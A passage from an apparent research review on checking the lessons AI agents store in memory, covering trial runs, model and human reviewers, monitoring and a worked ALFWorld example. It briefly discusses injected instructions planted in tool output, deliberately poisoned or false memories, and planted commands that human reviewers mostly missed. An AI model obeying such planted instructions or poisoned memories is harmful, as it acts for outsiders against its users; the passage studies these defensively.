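One of Tang and colleagues' agents learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This raised its score by 10.4 points on the tasks the rule was meant to help with, but the agent failed 3 of 16 look-alike tasks. It also applied the rule when the user wanted a second event or only a different reminder. The system then narrowed the rule to cases where exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. With the narrower rule, the gain fell to 7.6 points and the agent failed none of the look-alike tasks.

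Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output. It helped on several tasks but failed on 5 of 16 look-alike tasks, some of which were attacks in which an outsider had planted the instruction. The system found no condition that separated the tasks where the lesson helped from those where it failed, so it rejected the lesson.

In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. The rejected lessons included 101 that would have been kept if gain were the only requirement. On average, these 101 failed 23 percent of look-alikes, compared with 1.3 percent for the kept lessons.

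Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. A lesson counts as harmful here if it lowered the agent's score on tasks outside the trial. The last column shows the average score on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks with apps.

| Version | Harmful, of lessons kept | AppWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 78.8 |
| No narrowing of preconditions | 4.4% | 75.4 |
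| No monitoring after storage | 6.5% | 77.2 |
| No tasks already solved | 8.1% | 76.9 |
| A model's opinion in place of automatic checks | 9.4% | 74.1 |
| No look-alikes | 10.6% | 75.8 |
| Free-form notes instead of four parts | 11.3% | 72.9 |

The format of the lesson mattered as much as any of the tests. This may be partly because a free-form note doesn't state a precondition, so it is harder to find similar-looking cases that would expose its faults. The strongest competing method, which revises a running set of instructions based on feedback, had a harmful rate of 7.9 percent with the same model.

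The headline harmful rate of 3.6 percent may be too low. Tang and colleagues also break it down by benchmark, from 1.9 percent for school mathematics to 13.1 percent for questions about long conversations. Ten of the 14 benchmarks are above 3.6 percent, and their simple average is about 7 percent. The breakdown may cover lessons that had not gone through the full check, but the researchers don't explain the gap.

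### What trial runs need

A trial run is reliable only if the check on whether the task succeeded is reliable. When Tang and colleagues let a model judge success, harmful lessons became more than twice as common. An automatic check is easy to write for a flight booking or a piece of code, but much harder for a company strategy drafted by an agent. The trials also have to be harmless, so an agent testing a lesson about cancellations shouldn't cancel 16 real orders.

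Sixteen look-alikes is also a small sample. A lesson that does harm in one in ten look-alikes has about an 18 percent chance of passing all 16. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm is below one in 20, a developer would need to test 59 look-alikes and see no failures.

Chance can also make a harmless lesson fail a check. Lee and colleagues' agent failed 9.7 percent of the time on reruns. At that rate, an agent would fail at least one of 16 solved tasks about 80 percent of the time, even if the lesson changed nothing. Tang and colleagues address this by averaging repeated attempts and, where possible, using the same random seed with and without the lesson. Still, their main results don't show how many sound lessons the method rejected.

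Running forty tasks with and without a lesson can mean 80 runs, and the system considers up to three lessons per completed task. That much testing is reasonable for a rule that thousands of later runs will follow, but hard to justify for a note about where one user keeps invoices. Choosing the cases well saves some of this work. With a limit of eight trial cases, cases aimed at a lesson's likely weak points exposed about twice as many bad lessons as random ones did.

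Tang and colleagues' main tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are much weaker than current models. Newer models may write fewer bad lessons for the check to catch.

### Asking other models to review a lesson

A model can review a lesson without rerunning anything, but an agent reviewing its own work may repeat its original mistake. Suppose an airline's rules forbid using travel certificates to pay for changes to a booking. An agent tries this anyway and the payment fails. It concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, so its lesson recommends reordering them and paying with the certificate again.

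Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, tried to prevent this by dividing the work among three different models. Their method is called Execute-Distill-Verify:

1. Two models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four run records and drafts one to three lessons, stating when each applies.
3. The two models that did the task separately review each draft against all four records and the task's rules. The system keeps only the drafts that both approve.

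The instructions tell reviewers to reject by default, and to reject anything vague, unsupported or obvious. Comparing four records also gives some protection against lessons drawn from bad luck. A tool that works 84 percent of the time usually succeeds in at least three runs out of four, so a single failure looks like an exception.

Zhu and colleagues checked the reviewers' decisions against labels from people who judged whether each draft was correct. The drafts came from tasks in which an agent serves a shop's customers. The researchers report percentages but not the number of drafts. The table uses 125, the smallest number that fits all the percentages exactly.

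| Whose approval a draft needed | Sound drafts kept, of 100 | Wrong drafts kept, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 100 | 25 |
| Reviewer A | 90 | 10 |
| Reviewer B | 88 | 8 |
| Both reviewers | 82 | 3 |
| Random choice of equally many drafts | 68 | 17 |

Requiring both reviewers to approve a draft removed 22 of the 25 wrong drafts, but also 18 sound ones. A second reviewer is worth having only if it catches errors that the first one misses. It did here, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study added little to the classifier. If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, we would expect both to pass about 3.2 of the wrong drafts, and they passed 3. But if there really were only 25 wrong drafts, one or two different decisions could change these findings.

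The reviewers' effect on the agent's work was much smaller. On the same kind of tasks, the agent succeeded 82.2 percent of the time without memory, 87.1 percent with unreviewed lessons and 88.6 percent with reviewed ones. Most of the benefit came from comparing several runs before writing the lesson. Adding the same two-reviewer rule to a version of ReasoningBank that also compares four runs raised its score from 86.0 to 86.4 percent. Differences this small could easily be chance, given how much Ye and colleagues' agent varied from run to run.

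Removing most of the false lessons probably changed the average so little because four-fifths of the drafts were already sound, and a false lesson does no harm until the agent retrieves it for a task where it matters. The harm can then be large. Zhu and colleagues picked tasks where the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was false. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of 60 attempts with the false lesson, 55 percent with the lesson removed and 65 percent with it corrected. So a reviewer who can fix a lesson may do more good than one who can only reject it.

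This experiment could not measure some weaknesses of model reviewers. Different models may share a misconception. Both reviewers had also done the task themselves, so they might defend their own mistakes. The instructions put the task's rules and older lessons in the same field, so a false older lesson could look like an official rule.

### Changing a lesson's standing after it is stored

Some systems store lessons first and then track how well they work. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) represent a lesson's chance of helping with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters: α, which grows with evidence that the lesson helps, and β, which grows with evidence that it doesn't. Both start at 1, and the best single estimate of the lesson's chance of helping is α/(α + β).

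In the simplest version, α and β both start at 1, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 1 to β. A lesson that helped in its only try would get an estimated success rate of 2/3, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A lesson that helped in 97 of 100 tries would get 98/102, or 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher, at 100 percent against 97 percent.

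A lesson can be good for one task and bad for another, so Xu and colleagues train a small model to estimate α and β from the text of the task and the lesson, instead of simply counting. The system then draws a random value from each lesson's curve and favors lessons with high draws, so it sometimes tries a new lesson with little evidence behind it. To find out which lessons helped, it reruns the task with each one left out in turn. If the agent succeeds with all the lessons but fails without one of them, the system credits that lesson.

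Across five benchmarks of questions and coding problems, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 53.4 percent with this method, 49.5 percent with the best competing method and 48.2 percent without memory. Part of the lead comes from extra computing, since the system makes three attempts and picks the best. But when Xu and colleagues gave three competing methods the same number of attempts on two benchmarks, those methods still scored lower. The estimates of usefulness also helped, since accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the system chose lessons only by their similarity to the task.

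Tang and colleagues' ablation gives clearer evidence that monitoring lessons after they are stored helps. Their system drops a stored lesson if its expected effect too often fails to appear. When they removed this monitoring, the share of uses in which the expected effect failed to appear rose from 3.1 to 10.6 percent.

Revising lessons later can't replace checking them before they are kept, because the agent has to act on a bad lesson before anyone learns that it is bad. That is acceptable when the agent is answering exam questions, but not when it is issuing refunds or deleting files. Xu and colleagues' method, like trial runs, depends on knowing whether each answer was right.

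### Guidance written by people

Many developers give agents written guidance that did not come from the agent's own runs. One form is a skill, a folder of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that people had written or picked out. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of model and software. In three of the combinations, the agent also tried writing its own skills first. The table shows how often each one succeeded.

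| Agent | No skill | Skills from people | Skills the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The comparison between skills written by people and by agents is not quite fair to the agents. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them immediately, so these were not lessons from experience. Li and colleagues also found that agents sometimes failed to open the skills they had written, or spent so much effort writing them that too little was left for the task. Only some of the deficit came from confident but wrong advice. The size of the deficit also depends on the set-up. *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points.

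The reported benefit of skills from people is probably too high as well, because Li and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Agents did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when given skills from people. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs and could be chance. But in the run records, the researchers consistently found that the skill prescribed one correct but heavy procedure and did not mention when a simpler one would do, so experts, too, evidently leave out when a procedure applies.

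Compact skills also raised success more than the most exhaustive ones did, by 19 points compared with 0.7 points, although the longer skills may have belonged to harder tasks.

A newer result suggests that testing and revision matter more than who writes a skill. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a program that starts from a generic skill and repeatedly improves it. On SkillsBench, agents succeeded 60.7 percent of the time with the program's skills, 56.4 percent with skills written by people, 45.5 percent with no skills and 42.9 percent with skills they wrote themselves.

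Coding agents often read a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers describe a project and how to work on it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Compared with no file, the developers' own files raised success by 2.4 points, while files written by a model lowered it by 2 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of file was significant (*p* = 0.038), but it would not be after a standard correction for the four such comparisons the researchers made.

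The agents did follow the files. They used a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which raised costs by around 20 percent without solving noticeably more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar null result with two agents. In that study, agents failed because they could not write the necessary code, and more knowledge of the project would not have helped. A reviewer could approve every sentence of such a file as true even if the file raises costs without improving results.

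### Approving a lesson is a separate job

None of these experiments measured how many false lessons people let through when they approve or reject an agent's proposals. Writing a lesson and approving one take different abilities. An expert who writes a skill starts from what they know about the work, while a reviewer has to notice what is missing from somebody else's sentence, which may be persuasive.

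The two studies of human guidance also do not fully separate writing guidance from approving it. Some contributors to SkillsBench took their skills from public collections, so they were partly choosing among existing texts. Some of the developers in Gloaguen's study may have edited a model's draft. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from people selecting or correcting guidance, but neither study shows how much.

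Three people in Zhu's study came closest to reviewing lessons. To compare the memories that different methods produced, they read each stored lesson alongside the task, its rules and the run records, without knowing which method had produced it. They judged that 22 percent of the lessons from an agent that reflected on a single run endorsed a mistake the agent had made, compared with 5 percent for Execute-Distill-Verify. Zhu and colleagues treated these judgments as correct, so they didn't measure how often the three were wrong, and they don't report how often the three agreed.

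SkillsBench gives some idea of how long careful review takes. A maintainer spent 30 minutes on each submission after it passed four automated checks. Each submission contained a whole task as well as its skills, so a single lesson should take less time. Even at 10 minutes each, forty draft lessons would take a reviewer almost seven hours.

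## What carries over from institutions to reviewing agent memory

Many NASA managers ignored their lessons database, but an agent often can't ignore its memory, because software puts the lessons into the text it reads before each task. Reviewers therefore need to know which of the institutions' problems to expect in an agent's memory and which take a different form.

### Which failures carry over

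The problem of unread lessons is partly reversed in agents. A false entry in NASA's database did little damage if nobody opened it, but the same entry in an agent's memory could affect every run. Lee and colleagues linked 70 failures to wrong lessons, all on tasks that the agent could do without any lessons.

Agents don't always follow what they read, though. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering agents' memories. When they corrupted the records of past runs, agents did much worse on most tasks. When they replaced short written lessons with irrelevant text or strings of symbols, success rates barely changed, even in a system whose agents had no run records. Removing the lessons altogether did lower scores in that system, so the agents benefited from the text, but apparently not from its advice.

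This can be reconciled with Nakayashiki's experiment, in which a single lesson changed some models' choices. An average can stay steady while individual lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, and Nakayashiki's lessons were about the exact choice the model faced next. Most lessons probably make little difference, while a few make a large one.

People who are supposed to check an agent's memory behave much more like NASA's managers. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. Eleven rarely looked at individual entries in the agent's memory, and ten typically checked the memory only when results went wrong. One opened the memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many describing how the agent had carried out old tasks.

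The problem of poor-quality lessons carries over almost unchanged, because it mostly comes from lost context. An engineer who writes a report months after the event has forgotten the details. An agent's run record keeps all the details, but the model that writes the lesson may see only one run and can then make the lesson too narrow or too broad (*Who Remembers What?*, 2026). That paper's remedy is to review the whole store regularly, adjusting how widely each entry applies and merging duplicates. This has risks, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on continuously updated memory, repeated rewriting removed the conditions that limited where a lesson applied. Their tests on a simulated shopping site also show how much one entry can matter. A stored routine led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the item, and its success rate rose when the researchers deleted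 that routine.

Misgeneralization carries over too, especially when someone credits or blames a decision for an outcome that was due to chance. The model may write a lesson against a sound choice that happened to fail, and the reviewer, who also knows that the run failed, may find the lesson convincing. Unlike a hospital investigating a death after an operation, a developer can repeat the run to find out whether the failure was bad luck.

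Review fatigue is likely to be worse with agents. NASA's centers added only 265 lessons to the database in six years, partly because busy engineers disliked writing them, and review still lapsed at half of the centers. That reluctance doesn't limit agents, so a company with a few hundred of them could produce more than 265 lessons in a week.

Better software may make reviewing less tiresome. In Zhang and colleagues' MemoSync trial, 44 people used a coding agent that proposed memories for approval, showed which ones it was using and flagged any it had not followed. Of two other groups of 44, one had automatic memory and the other had a shared text file. The MemoSync group averaged about 25 approvals, edits and similar actions over four sessions, compared with less than one in the other groups, but reported no more workload. It also scored 59.8 percent on the programming tasks, compared with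 47.7 percent for automatic memory and 51.1 percent for the text file.

This is encouraging, but nobody planted false lessons, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers catch them. The group was already ahead in the first session, when there was little memory to review, and part of its lead may have come from how the software chose memories for each task. Twenty-five actions in about two hours is a much lighter load than hundreds of lessons a week.

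### Three reasons for optimism

One objection to the comparison with institutions is that agents keep complete records. A reviewer can check any specific claim against those records instead of relying on what an engineer remembers.

But the records are long, and they don't include an explanation of what caused the result. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words of ordinary English. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students read records of failed runs and looked for the step that was the root cause of each failure. When two of them worked on the same run, they chose the same step only 40 percent of the time, and 38 percent of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked which steps were errors, which sounds easier, but their agreement was still only moderate. A run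 record is therefore much better for disproving a specific claim than for finding out why a run failed.

A model can shorten the search. The reviewers for *SearchAuditor* started from passages that a model had marked as likely errors, and they could move or reject any of the marks. But a hurried reviewer may read only the marked passages.

A second objection is that developers can easily test an agent's lessons. This is the biggest difference from institutions, none of which compared staff who had their lessons database with similar staff who did not. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports such a comparison for GitHub's coding agent. Developers accepted 90 percent of the agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it did not. GitHub also planted false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and its agents consistently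 noticed and corrected them.

Those were easy cases, though, because each planted memory contradicted the code. A lesson that cites real code but draws too broad a rule from it would be harder to catch. The 7-point gain is also for the memory as a whole, which could still contain harmful entries. Finding those would take admission tests, which need many runs and a reliable way to check success.

The third objection is that developers can undo mistakes. A log like Anthropic's makes it easy to restore an old version of a file, but somebody first has to notice that the lesson is bad. By then, an agent may have sent refunds to the wrong customers, and other lessons may be based on runs in which the agent followed the bad one.

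Good records of where lessons came from make the cleanup easier. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes a common format for agent memory and finds that the field recording each entry's source helped most in recovering a deliberately poisoned store. To find later lessons derived from a bad one, a developer would also need to know which lessons the agent had read in each run.

### A week's review queue

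Suppose a company's agents propose 400 lessons a week, and 40 of them are harmful, meaning that agents would do worse with them than without. Both numbers are assumptions, although one in ten is not far-fetched, since people judged a fifth of the drafts in Zhu's study to be wrong. Suppose also that every lesson enters memory unless someone rejects it. If the reviewer reads all 400 and *d* is the share of harmful lessons they catch, then:

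harmful lessons kept = 40 × (1 − *d*)

The closest thing to a measured value of *d* comes from Anthropic's study of planted commands. Testers caught 13.6 percent of them overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Those testers were approving commands in the middle of other work, so their rates would apply to lessons only if people reviewed lessons the same way. The 50 and 80 percent rates are assumptions.

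| What the reviewer does | Harmful lessons caught | Harmful lessons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Reads all 400, catching 5% | 2 | 38 |
| Reads all 400, catching 13.6% | 5.4 | 34.6 |
| Reads all 400, catching 17% | 6.8 | 33.2 |
| Reads all 400, catching 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Reads all 400, catching 80% | 32 | 8 |
| Reads a random 40, catching 80% | 3.2 | 36.8 |

A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of the harmful lessons lowers their share of memory from 10 percent to 8.8 percent. If the reviewer also rejected 3 percent of the sound lessons, the company would lose about 11 sound lessons, twice the number of harmful ones caught.

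Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much by itself. Even if eight people with 50 lessons each all stayed close to the early rate of 17 percent, they would still let 33 harmful lessons through. They would have to read differently, and that takes time. Reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run record in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), and 30 to 40 minutes on a first pass in *TRAIL* (2025), which asked for more detail. At 10 minutes each, 400 lessons would take 67 hours, and nobody has shown that 10 minutes is enough to catch 80 percent of the harmful ones.

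Sending people fewer lessons to review works only if something else screens the rest, or if unread lessons stay out of memory. In the last row, someone who carefully reads 40 random lessons catches fewer harmful ones than someone who clicks through all 400 at the testers' overall rate of 13.6 percent.

An automatic check could screen the lessons. The two model reviewers in Zhu's study let through 3 of 25 wrong drafts and 82 of 100 sound ones. At those rates, 300 of the 400 lessons would remain, about 5 of them harmful, and the company would lose 65 sound ones. Suppose a person then spends 10 minutes on each of the 30 remaining lessons that could do the most damage. If those 30 include half of the remaining harmful lessons, and the person catches 80 percent of that half, about 3 harmful lessons would enter memory. The reading would take five hours.

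Nearly all of the improvement in this example comes from the automatic check. The 80 percent is also optimistic here, since a lesson that got past two models may convince a person too. In Anthropic's study, testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed.

Whether the five hours are worth it depends on how much damage a harmful lesson does. If we ignore sound lessons lost by mistake, review pays for itself when

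*p* × *d* × *H* > *t*

where *p* is the share of lessons that are harmful, *H* is the time it would take to repair the damage from one of them, and *t* is the time spent reading each lesson. The table uses 10 minutes for *t*.

| Which lessons the person reads | Harmful (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Damage needed to justify review (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, with no automatic check | 10% | 13.6% | 12 hours |
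| All 400, with no automatic check | 10% | 80% | 2 hours |
| All 300 that pass the check | 1.6% | 80% | 13 hours |
| The 30 riskiest that pass the check | 8% | 80% | 2.6 hours |

When an automatic check is good, it isn't worth a person's time to read everything that passes. A bad lesson about refunds or deleting files could easily waste more than 2.6 hours, but a bad one about the format of a report probably wouldn't.

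### A procedure for reviewing lessons

The evidence supports the following steps to different degrees. Nobody has tested them together.

1. *Test the lesson before a person reads it.* Try it on tasks it should help with, on similar-looking tasks where it shouldn't apply and on tasks the agent already solves. If no program can judge the results, have two different models review the lesson against several run records. Support is fairly good where a program can check success, and weaker elsewhere.

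2. *Send people few items, chosen by risk.* A person should see lessons that could cause lasting damage or reach many users, along with those that the tests couldn't settle. The evidence is strong that people miss a lot in a long queue, but weak that a shorter queue is enough to fix this. Developers who used MemoSync for a week on their own projects didn't want to confirm preferences they had already stated outright. One tempting shortcut is to let software learn from the reviewer's habits. Munirathinam's design has an optional feature that approves a kind of change automatically after enough consistent decisions, so a reviewer who approved everything by reflex would soon switch off the review.

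3. *Show the run record and the scope condition.* The reviewer should see the few relevant steps first, with the full record a click away. Support is moderate for agents and indirect for people. When Lee's agent opened a past run, what it found changed its plan 43 percent of the time. Scope deserves particular attention because people find it hard to keep track of. MemoSync users scored 94 percent on knowing what the agent remembered, but only 76 percent on knowing whether a memory applied to one session, one project or all their work.

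4. *Judge the decision separately from its outcome.* Ask whether the choice was sensible given what the agent knew, ideally before the reviewer sees how the run ended. There is strong evidence that outcomes bias people's judgment, but only weak evidence for this remedy. A similar instruction helped the models in Nakayashiki's experiment somewhat, but nobody has tried it on people who review lessons.

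5. *Name an owner.* Someone should be responsible for answering questions about the lesson and withdrawing it if necessary. Support is weak and comes from cases such as MarineOrg, where a project used its lessons after assigning each action to a named person.

6. *Set a date to recheck the lesson.* It is well established that advice goes out of date, but not that expiry dates improve decisions. Deleting unused lessons, as GitHub does with Copilot's, is a different measure. It clears out clutter, but the clock can restart whenever Copilot checks and uses a memory, so a harmful lesson that an agent used every day would stay for as long as its citation held up.

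7. *Move stable lessons into tested code or fixed instructions.* One of GitHub's examples is a memory that a version number must match in three files. A test that fails whenever the numbers differ would do the same job without relying on the agent to remember. Support for this step is mostly common sense. Ontario's checklists are a reminder that an instruction can go unheeded, so code is the better choice where it is possible.

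### One lesson from start to finish

ExpeL's false rule about lamps makes a good test because the error is real and the run record survives. According to the rule, an ALFWorld task of looking at an object under a lamp is complete once the lamp is on and the object is there, "either on the surface or in your hand". In fact, the object must be in the agent's hand. The rule, the vase task and the run record below come from the experiment. The rest illustrates how a review could go.

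*Test.* One of Lee's test tasks was to look at a vase under the desk lamp. Without memory, the agent solved it in all three runs. With the rule, it turned on the lamp while the vase sat on the desk, declared the task finished and failed. A developer who tried the rule on a few tasks like this, several times each to allow for chance, would see the agent do worse. The rule needs to be corrected rather than given a narrower scope condition, because it is wrong about the tasks it is meant for.

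*Selection.* A mistake in a game wouldn't normally deserve a person's time, but if hundreds of later runs will use the rule an agent drew from it, the rule goes to a reviewer.

*Run record.* The reviewer sees the rule next to the relevant turns of the successful run with the pencil. If the rule were right, the game would have ended once the lamp was on, but it continued until the agent picked up the pencil. The reviewer can see this in a minute or two without having to work out anything else about the run.

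Which run's record a reviewer checks matters a lot. ExpeL drew the rule from several successful runs, and a run in which the agent was already holding the object when the lamp came on would have fitted both the false rule and the true one. The pencil run was in the batch that led ExpeL to add the words about the surface, so software that shows each change next to the runs behind it would have shown reviewers the pencil run.

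*Decision and outcome.* Because the run succeeded, everything the agent did looks useful. The reviewer asks what each action achieved and concludes that turning on the lamp was necessary but not enough.

*Correction.* The reviewer rewrites the rule: "In ALFWorld tasks that ask you to look at an object under a lamp, hold the object and turn on the lamp. The order does not matter. If the lamp is on and the game continues, check that you are holding the object." The developer reruns the tests with the new version, because a person's correction can be wrong too.

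*Owner and date.* The entry names the developer who maintains the agent's connection to the game. That developer will recheck the rule in six months, or sooner if a new version of the game comes out.

*Code.* The software let the agent end the task early, either with a command the researchers had added or by replying without using a tool. The game ends by itself when the agent succeeds, so an agent that stops while the game is still running has not finished. The developer could change the software to point this out and ask the agent to confirm before stopping. That would give the agent a chance to recover from this false rule and any other that made it stop too soon.
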